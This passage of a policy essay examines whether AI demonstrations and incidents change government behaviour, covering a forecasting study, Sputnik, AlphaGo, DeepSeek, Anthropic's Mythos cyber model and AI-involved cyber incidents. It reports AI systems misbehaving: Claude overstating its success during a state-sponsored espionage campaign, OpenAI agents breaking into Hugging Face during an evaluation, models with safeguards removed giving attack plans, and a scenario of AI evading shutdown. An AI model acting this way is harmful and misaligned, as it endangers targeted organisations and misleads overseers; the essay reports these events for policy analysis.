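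These cases cannot settle whether experience matters more than reports. Officials who are already interested in AI are more likely to ask for demonstrations, and their staff are more likely to remember the striking ones. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign officials to try a system or read about it, then compare what they do afterwards. There seems to be no published experiment like this. The closest work compares kinds of written message. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. Reports therefore shouldn't be dismissed, since a well-chosen story can get a legislator's attention without a demonstration.

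### How far sceptics expected to change their minds

A demonstration may have little effect on someone who starts out sure that the danger is remote. A claim circulating online misreports a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. According to the claim, sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25%, even after a series of AI disasters with a rising death toll. Both numbers are in the study's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, but the 0.25% is the answer to a different question.

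The study brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants included AI safety researchers. For eight weeks they read, debated online and held one-to-one calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

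These estimates were of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked participants to suppose that a particular event happened by 2030 and estimate the chance again.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned group's estimate if it happens |
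|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning shot" | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| "Escalating warning shots" (about ten minutes' thought) | 0.20% | 0.32% | 37% |
| "Escalating warning shots" (about an hour's thought) | 0.25% | 1.30% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% |

All the figures are medians. "Escalating warning shots" meant two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. After thinking for about an hour, the sceptics estimated 1.30% for this case, about five times the figure in the online claim. The mix-up is understandable, since 0.25% also appears in the report as the sceptics' estimate of the chance that the escalating events would happen at all.

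An increase from 0.10% to 1.30% multiplies the odds by about 13, even though it looks small. Someone who started at 25% and treated the event as equally strong evidence would end at about 81%. Even the weaker evidence that moved a sceptic from 0.10% to 0.25% would move someone from 25% to about 45%. The calculation is only illustrative, because the medians may come from different people, but it shows that a sceptic can take an event very seriously and still consider a catastrophe unlikely.

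Several sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard even for an AI that had killed many people. They also tended to expect society to respond well to early signs of harm. Disasters could even lower the chance of an eventual catastrophe if they make governments act. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the study described a similar response to the release of GPT-4, saying that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI more seriously.

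However, people don't predict their own reactions very reliably. When the concerned group spent an hour on the escalating events instead of ten minutes, its median estimate fell from 37% to 17%. The question had greatly increased their worry before, but now it reduced it. Individual answers also varied widely, with one concerned participant giving 6% and another 90%.

Someone can give a low estimate of the risk and still support regulation. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. A politician with similar views could support strict rules after a disaster while thinking extinction very unlikely.

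The study also suggests that it matters who vouches for a demonstration. Sceptics expected to learn most, after accounting for the likelihood of each event, from finding out whether other superforecasters had become more worried about AI. If prominent AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median sceptic's view would not change. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The participants were forecasters and researchers, not politicians, so the percentages do not carry over to governments. But ministers also have people whose judgement they trust, and a demonstration that convinces only AI safety researchers may not persuade them.

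### Habituation

Habituation means that people react less as similar events recur and come to seem normal. The essay on warning shots uses drones as its example. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. By 2026, journalists were covering assaults by ground robots in Ukraine as defence-industry news. Ten years earlier, footage of soldiers surrendering to machines would probably have caused a worldwide sensation.

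A calm reaction to a repeated event can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, an event that people already expect should hardly change their beliefs. But if the earlier events were evidence of danger, people who reason this way have already raised their estimate of it, while habituated people have stopped reacting without raising theirs. The two groups are hard to tell apart from outside because neither will call an urgent meeting when the next event happens.

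Attention to ChatGPT faded and then returned in its first weeks. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that about a fifth of the users they studied joined the discussion within twelve days. The number of tweets fell from mid-December until the new year, then rose in January after news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version. Holidays and fresh news probably explain this pattern better than habituation does, and nine weeks is too short to tell whether people had become harder to impress.

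Totals can also hide habituation. Newcomers kept joining the discussion of ChatGPT, so it could have stayed lively even if the first users had lost interest. Similarly, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI was still high in 2025, but that could mean either that the same legislators remained worried or that others had just become interested. A good test of habituation would follow the same officials through several demonstrations of increasing power.

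Habituation makes demonstrations hard to time. Officials who are shown each new ability as it appears stay informed but may never be surprised, while a demonstration delayed until there is something shocking to show may come too late for anyone to act on it.

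## When a demonstration leads governments to compete rather than restrain

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo's victories at Go as a debatable sign of progress towards general intelligence. Two professors who advised the Chinese government called them a Sputnik moment, a sign that a rival was ahead. The matches could support either interpretation, because they showed both what a machine could do and who had built it.

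Officials who fear the technology itself have a reason to slow down its developers, including their own, and to seek agreement with rivals who face the same danger. Officials who fear a rival's lead would increase that danger by slowing their own developers, so they tend to fund research, train specialists, relax rules that delay companies and deny the rival what it needs. The two fears can also combine. In 1957, American politicians feared that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads, and they responded by asking for more American rockets.

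### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It was a metal sphere that measured 22 inches across, weighed 184 pounds and sent out radio signals. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a book on President Eisenhower's leadership, both superpowers had promised to launch a satellite during an international research programme that ran until the end of 1958. Americans had assumed the United States would go first.

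The administration had less reason to be surprised. The deputy defense secretary told Eisenhower that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier. The government had assigned the satellite to a separate scientific project to avoid disrupting missile development. But Sputnik's weight astonished American scientists because it implied that the Soviets had a very powerful rocket.

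Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Senator Stuart Symington called it further proof of Soviet superiority in missiles and blamed the president's budget cuts. NASA's history of the period quotes Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, as saying that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no preparations to deploy long-range missiles, but Eisenhower could not cite this evidence because he was keeping the flights secret.

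The American public may have been calmer about Sputnik than the politicians were. In a survey begun days after the launch, 95% of Americans knew of the satellite, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski attributes the crisis mainly to politicians and journalists, and adds that scientists and the defence industry saw a chance to get more government money.

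After Sputnik, Eisenhower appointed a science adviser in November and eventually accepted about $2 billion in extra defence spending. In 1958 the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for military space work, and Congress created NASA for civilian work. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $49.5 million in 1958 to $132.9 million in 1959, according to NSF records. The budget had already more than doubled between 1956 and 1957, before Sputnik, so the launch sped up existing growth.

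Competition left some room for cooperation. No country protested when Sputnik crossed its territory, which helped establish the freedom of space that Eisenhower wanted for reconnaissance satellites. *50 Years Ago* recounts that in November 1958 he sent Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, to the United Nations to help reach an agreement on space policy.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. The second match was in China, and AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* reports that the authorities blocked live video at the last minute. De Seta writes that the ban also covered text commentary, probably because officials worried about national pride.

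On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, the government set up an office under the science ministry that September, with 15 other agencies, to carry out the plan.

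The evidence that AlphaGo prompted the plan is thin. Several publications repeat the claim, but it appears to come from one New York Times article that relied on the two unnamed professors, as Quartz points out. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whom de Seta quotes, wrote that the excitement in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

The government had also been preparing for some time. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) lists several earlier plans, and other sources complete the sequence.

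| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | AI is the 11th item in the "Internet Plus" policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries and agencies publish a robotics plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 technology "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| December 2016 | Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, publishes proposals for China's AI development |
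| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject, with substantial funding |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan |

Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo only two months before the plan appeared, and AI already had megaproject status by then. Lee Sedol's earlier defeat is more likely to have influenced the plan. Ding reports that it prompted officials to reconsider their strategy immediately, but four months later they still left AI off the list of megaprojects, adding it the following February. AlphaGo may well have helped move AI up the government's priorities, but China already had an AI policy before the matches.

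Domestic motives could explain much of China's AI plan even without AlphaGo. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, argue that the science ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. They also point to the rising cost of healthcare in an ageing country and to transport in its large cities. One of them, Elsa Kania, puts more weight on international competition. The plan also shows that a government can compete and still plan some restraint, since it called for laws, ethical standards and safety supervision.

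### DeepSeek's R1 and a new president

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It matched OpenAI's o1 model on several benchmarks at a reported training cost of under $6 million, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out earlier research. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a weaker version of a leading chip, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.

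Wider alarm came a week later, on 27 January, when American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025) judged that the Trump administration had been as unprepared as investors. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American App Store. Trump told House Republicans that American industries had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He added that cheaper AI could be a positive development, according to The Hill's *Trump*. The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2025) told a House committee that his worst fears had come true with this "AI Sputnik moment".

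The main policies behind this language predated the alarm. The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’* reports that in the same speech, Trump referred to an order he had signed the week before to revoke Biden's AI regulations. He had also announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme days earlier. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the effort to build American capacity and limit China's access to chips even earlier.

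Biden, like Trump, stressed rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that in his farewell address on 15 January he said "America — not China — must lead the world" on AI, though he also asked for safeguards. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recalled that in private his senior officials mentioned ethics, misinformation and jobs but always came back to beating China.

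The change of president therefore explains the loss of Biden's safety-testing duties much better than DeepSeek does. A Democratic successor would probably also have called R1 a challenge to American industry, but might have kept those duties. DeepSeek seems to have made existing policies more urgent and easier to defend. A speech given on the day of the sell-off cannot show whether DeepSeek changed later decisions.

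R1 also gave officials a reason to worry about the technology itself. Anyone could download the model, and if capable models were becoming cheap to build, rules aimed at a few companies with large computing budgets would not cover all of them. Even officials who cared only about the rivalry with China could draw opposite conclusions. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* argues that export restrictions had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, which suggests that the controls backfired. Others could reply that the controls should be tighter, because DeepSeek had relied on chips that the first controls let through.

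### Cause or justification?

A demonstration can be both a cause of policy and a pretext for it, as Sputnik was for federal education aid in the United States. Stewart McClure was chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education in 1957. In a Senate Historical Office interview, *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), he recalled that the Senate had repeatedly passed bills for federal aid to schools that then died in the House. After Sputnik, he wrote a memo urging the committee's chair, Lister Hill, to present education aid as a defence measure. McClure also came up with the name National Defense Education Act, which he considered a horrible title but an effective one.

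McClure told this story 25 years later and was proud of his part in it. But Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible for education, also recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to emphasise mathematics and science. Sputnik did not give either man the idea, but it probably got the bill through Congress, since earlier attempts at federal aid had failed. The opportunity had almost passed by the summer of 1958, when Time's *Education* reported that the call for better schools had been "reduced to a whisper" while the bills sat in committee. Eisenhower signed the Act on 2 September.

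A proposal's age therefore doesn't show whether a demonstration caused a government to adopt it. Better evidence would be former opponents changing their votes, officials rewriting the measure to fit what they had just seen, or budgets rising above earlier internal plans. If the same people had already announced the same measure with the same funding, the demonstration only helped them justify it, as with Trump's deregulation and infrastructure programme. Drafts and budget requests from before March 2016 would show how much AlphaGo changed China's plan, if they became public.

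### What favours a competitive response

In all three cases a foreign developer gave the demonstration, which made it easy to describe as another country's success. Nobody was hurt, so there were no victims to demand compensation or restrictions, and backlash against the technology itself was less likely.

The demonstrations varied more in practical value. Sputnik's rocket had an obvious military use, and R1 threatened the profits of American companies. AlphaGo only played a board game, so officials had to infer that similar methods would matter for industry or defence.

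Whether a government responds by competing seems to depend more on its leaders' existing commitments than on any feature of the demonstration. Trump already wanted to win an AI race. Eisenhower had never thought of his satellite programme as a race, and he spent months scaling back the plans of members of Congress who did. His reluctance limited the American response to Sputnik but did not prevent it.

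Because these three cases all ended in competition, they are not enough to establish that their shared features caused it. For the European Union, ChatGPT also came from a foreign company, had obvious economic value and had no victims at launch, yet the EU extended a law it had been negotiating since 2021. A foreign success may push a government to compete mainly when its leaders already see the subject as a contest. Even that view does not rule out restraint, since the British government held it and still founded an institute to test advanced models.

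### Whether it is reasonable to compete

Sometimes a rival's lead really is dangerous. Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets were more powerful than the American government had believed, and an American pause would not have made them less powerful. With AI, a country that is well ahead has time to test for dangerous abilities before a release, while one that has fallen behind may have little say over safety rules. Competition can also lead governments to fund things that are useful in themselves, such as the science teaching and research that followed Sputnik.

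A simple inequality shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of finishing first by q and the chance of a catastrophe by r. If L is the loss from a rival's victory and C is the loss from a catastrophe, racing is worthwhile when:

q × L > r × C

Supporters of competition tend to think that losing to a rival would be very harmful. Opponents think that racing adds a large risk of catastrophe, that the catastrophe would do great harm, and that racing improves a country's chance of winning less than it appears to. If the rival also speeds up, neither country's chance of winning may improve, but both have less time for safety work.

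*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if Americans insist that it is. It cites the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely created the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance. China's 2017 plan shows that it wanted to lead the world in AI, which is a weaker aim than reaching superintelligence first. An American politician could fairly cite the plan as evidence of competition, but not of a race to superintelligence.

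*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Trump was still citing competition with China in 2026.

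A government can also overestimate its rival. Eisenhower had appointed a committee before Sputnik's launch, and in November 1957 it reported that Soviet missiles might leave American bombers almost defenceless by 1959. It recommended increasing the planned initial force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. In fact, Soviet warheads were still too large for the rockets' nose cones, and Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones. Eisenhower did not know all of this, but the U-2 photographs gave him grounds to resist the larger demands. He kept the flights secret, so most of his critics never saw the evidence that might have changed their minds.

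## Capabilities that only experts can see

Anyone with a free account could try ChatGPT and form an opinion of it, but hardly anyone could do that with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. By mid-April about 40 companies had access, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to start fixing the weaknesses the model found in their systems.

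Most ministers would have learned little from access alone. Anyone can see whether a chatbot has written a good speech, but only a security specialist can tell whether a software flaw is real and how much damage an attacker could do with it. Decision-makers therefore had to trust Anthropic, the companies it had chosen or their own governments' experts.

### Who vouched for Mythos

Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute then published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In those tests, Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set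 off security alerts, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood says that governments thought they needed independent verification. The institute could provide it because it had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier systems. The institute designed the tests, but could run them early only because Anthropic gave it the model.

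Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the results supported Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities, but Quinn, a technology journalist, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic described. Both readings are defensible, because the institute confirmed that Mythos was better at attacks than earlier models but did not establish how much danger it posed to a bank with a good security team.

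### Finance ministries and central banks

American finance officials acted before the institute's results came out. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Either Bessent and Powell took Anthropic's word for the danger or other officials had already advised them privately.

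The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of a group that plans for disruption to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that the British Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre would also attend the meeting. On 22 April the group concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group includes the institutions it was assessing, so its conclusion is not independent evidence that they were ready.

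Mythos also took up much of the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington, though reports differed on how much. Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) and a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times both reported that the model dominated discussions. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that the war in the Middle East had dominated the talks and that Mythos had added "a layer of dread". Even by that account, a model that almost nobody present had used became a leading topic within ten days.

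Several officials treated Mythos as a sign that similar models would follow. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said it was not a one-off event, and Canada's finance minister called it a "test case" for how governments react to new technologies (Lord, 2026, The Canadian Press). Mythos was a warning shot for at least some of these officials, because it had not harmed anyone and they expected more such models.

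Most European regulators could not test the model, and some complained that this left them uninformed. The new head of the European Banking Authority said his agency was still considering how best to respond. A senior European banker told the Financial Times that the danger was "obviously serious" if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

### The White House

The Trump administration had little reason to take Anthropic's word. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to remove its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*). Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in 2025 that winning the future of AI would take building, not worrying about safety.

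Even so, Mythos alarmed Vance. After a White House briefing in April, he held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. In Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, people familiar with the call said he warned that such models could expose small-town banks, hospitals and water plants to attacks that local governments could not handle. The administration asked Anthropic to hold off on giving more organisations access and put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of its response. Some officials thought this was an overreaction.

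The White House then drafted an executive order. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes a draft that would have let companies voluntarily share models with the government up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing on 21 May, hours after technology companies phoned to object. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the cancellation to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive.

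Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. It directs agencies to strengthen government networks and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws.

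The order doesn't name Mythos, so we can't tell from its text alone what prompted it. But it calls on officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get AI security tools, which closely matches the list of potential victims Vance gave in April. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats the order as a major change of policy. It was a large change in attention and in the effort put into defence, but developers could still refuse to share their models.

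On 12 June the Commerce Department took a much harsher step, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to comply. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the directive by letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records.

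Unlike the executive order, the directive bound Anthropic immediately, but it lasted only 18 days. It also targeted foreigners' access to the models rather than the models' development. A government worried about rivals would have as much reason to issue it as one worried about the technology itself.

### Whether the public noticed

The American public seems to have reacted much less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and a similar number, mostly the same people, in June and July. In the first survey, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 76% in the second. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the first and 68% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

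The survey could detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same period. But it did not ask about Mythos itself, so some people may have heard of the model without changing their general views. About half of American adults had also already heard a lot about AI by February, up from 26% in 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, half of the 2,000 American adults surveyed by Verasight were not familiar with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). This is weak evidence about Mythos, since people often know a product without knowing who runs the company, but it suggests that many Americans were not following the story closely while finance ministers were discussing it in Washington.

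### OpenAI's "Critical" label

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its safety framework. The public had no direct way to check this. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities.

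There is no clear sign that the label changed any government's policy. Four weeks later the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Other alarming news had appeared in those four weeks, and the timing alone does not show that either document was a response to Astra.

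Gwern pointed out that people can always explain away an alarming event after it happens. OpenAI had said beforehand what would count as critical, which might have been expected to solve this problem, but only OpenAI had promised to do anything when a model reached that level. The June executive order relied on the National Security Agency's own classified threshold, so OpenAI's label triggered no duty under it. Mythos had also made dangerous cyber models less surprising by September, and officials may have grown used to them.

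Officials may nonetheless have responded in private. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working on secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that, as of 10 September, the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. This secrecy makes it hard for anyone outside government to tell whether a company's warning has had an effect.

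### The word of insiders

Some warnings come from people who work on the models and don't include a test that outsiders can examine. AI company employees issued a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's departure, over fears that the company was losing control, added to calls for Washington to halt the rapid advance of American AI. Gonzalez also attributes these calls to Anthropic's admission that people had used its models to try to develop biological weapons, so the resignation's separate effect is unclear.

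Coxon left before his equity in the company vested, according to a September 2026 report by NDTV. A person who gives up money to deliver a warning is probably sincere, but he can still be wrong. A letter from many employees is less likely to reflect one person's grievance, but colleagues often share the same information and assumptions, so fifty signatures are weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions.

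It is hard to connect either the letter or the resignation to a particular government decision. Legislators had something more definite to cite after an incident. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

### Demonstrations for legislators

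Demonstrations can help legislators grasp specialists' claims. In April 2026 a counterterrorism research centre and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed briefing at which members of Congress tried AI models without safeguards. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, which draws on a Politico story, describes one test in which researchers asked two models to plan an attack on a public event in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the one with its safeguards removed gave detailed instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in less than three seconds.

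Representative August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and asked for guardrails, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on their new models in separate classified sessions the same month. Garbarino, who had seen a similar demonstration, put more stress on defence and competition, saying such partnerships would help the government prepare for threats and protect American AI development from China.

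In a June demonstration for Garbarino, Anthropic told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system, presumably a mock-up, and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and repaired the same flaw, according to The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). Garbarino called the demonstration "scary", but he was already paying attention to AI and had been holding private meetings with AI leaders.

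Legislators at both demonstrations saw a machine comply with a dangerous request, but they had no way to judge how dangerous the result was. A fluent plan for an attack may not work, and it may add little to what a determined person could find elsewhere. Seeing a single successful hack also doesn't show legislators how often the model fails. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported that Mythos completed the simulated attack in only 3 of its 10 attempts. Legislators could learn more if the organisers also showed them failures and let an outside specialist choose the tasks.

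### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

A company that says its product is too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic does campaign for stricter AI oversight, and Tom's Hardware reports that it gave $20 million to a political group with that aim.

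Restricted access can also be good for business. In April, the chief executive of Morgan Stanley said his bank was using Mythos to look for ways to continuously improve its systems, and called AI "our friend". That same week, OpenAI announced its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for a limited number of vetted users. These commercial benefits are a reason to give Anthropic's claims less weight than an outside test, though they do not show that the claims were false.

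The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much less:

new odds = old odds × P(claim | dangerous) / P(claim | not dangerous)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would announce a danger 90% of the time when it was real and 60% of the time when it was not. The announcement multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.5, so an official who thought it 10% likely should now think it about 14% likely. An outside test that flags 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones multiplies the odds by 9, which would take the same official from 14% to 60%. This assumes that the test's errors are independent of the company's. An official who thinks the company would raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real should ignore its announcement but still take the test seriously.

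The AI Security Institute's results partly answer the objection because they support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a clear advance in cyber ability, though not its broader warning of severe harm to economies and national security. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, which was testing the model, also said that it revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing. The June export directive shows that alarm can hurt a developer, but Anthropic probably did not foresee it in April, so the directive is weak evidence about the company's motives.

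### Fewer people, or people who can act faster

Mythos seems to have alarmed fewer people than ChatGPT did, but many of those it did alarm could act immediately. Australia's department wrote its urgent brief about ChatGPT more than two months after the release, and cited public and press interest as a reason. Bessent and Powell met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, before the public could have pressured them. Within ten weeks, the US government had issued an executive order and briefly restricted exports of two models.

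Some of this speed depended on work governments had done since 2023. Britain had an institute with three years of test results partly because of the events that followed ChatGPT's release. Central banks and finance ministries already supervised banks' defences and could discuss Mythos in meetings they already held. A warning about a danger that no ministry was responsible for might have spread more slowly.

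The small audience also made the response easier to weaken. Technology companies stopped the May order with a few phone calls, and the version Trump signed cut the period for sharing models from 90 days to 30. About two-thirds of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but most could not see the capability or follow the negotiations.

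## Cyber incidents involving AI and the political reaction to them

The officials whom Mythos alarmed in the spring of 2026 feared future attacks, but three actual attacks show how governments respond to an incident. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its model Claude to break into organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In November 2026 an attack led the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits to take down its online services.

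### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2025, describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September and blamed on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude also overstated its success, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

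Anthropic, whose product the spies had used, was the source for all of this, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its claims. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, took the campaign as a sign of much worse to come and wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulation a priority at once. Yann LeCun replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy.

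The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing on 17 December. It also invited executives from Google Cloud and a quantum security firm, so the hearing covered other new cybersecurity problems as well as the campaign. Six days before the hearing, Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI. The campaign was a warning shot for Murphy, but it did not move the administration towards restraint.

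### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, running on an unreleased model, had probably carried it out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation".

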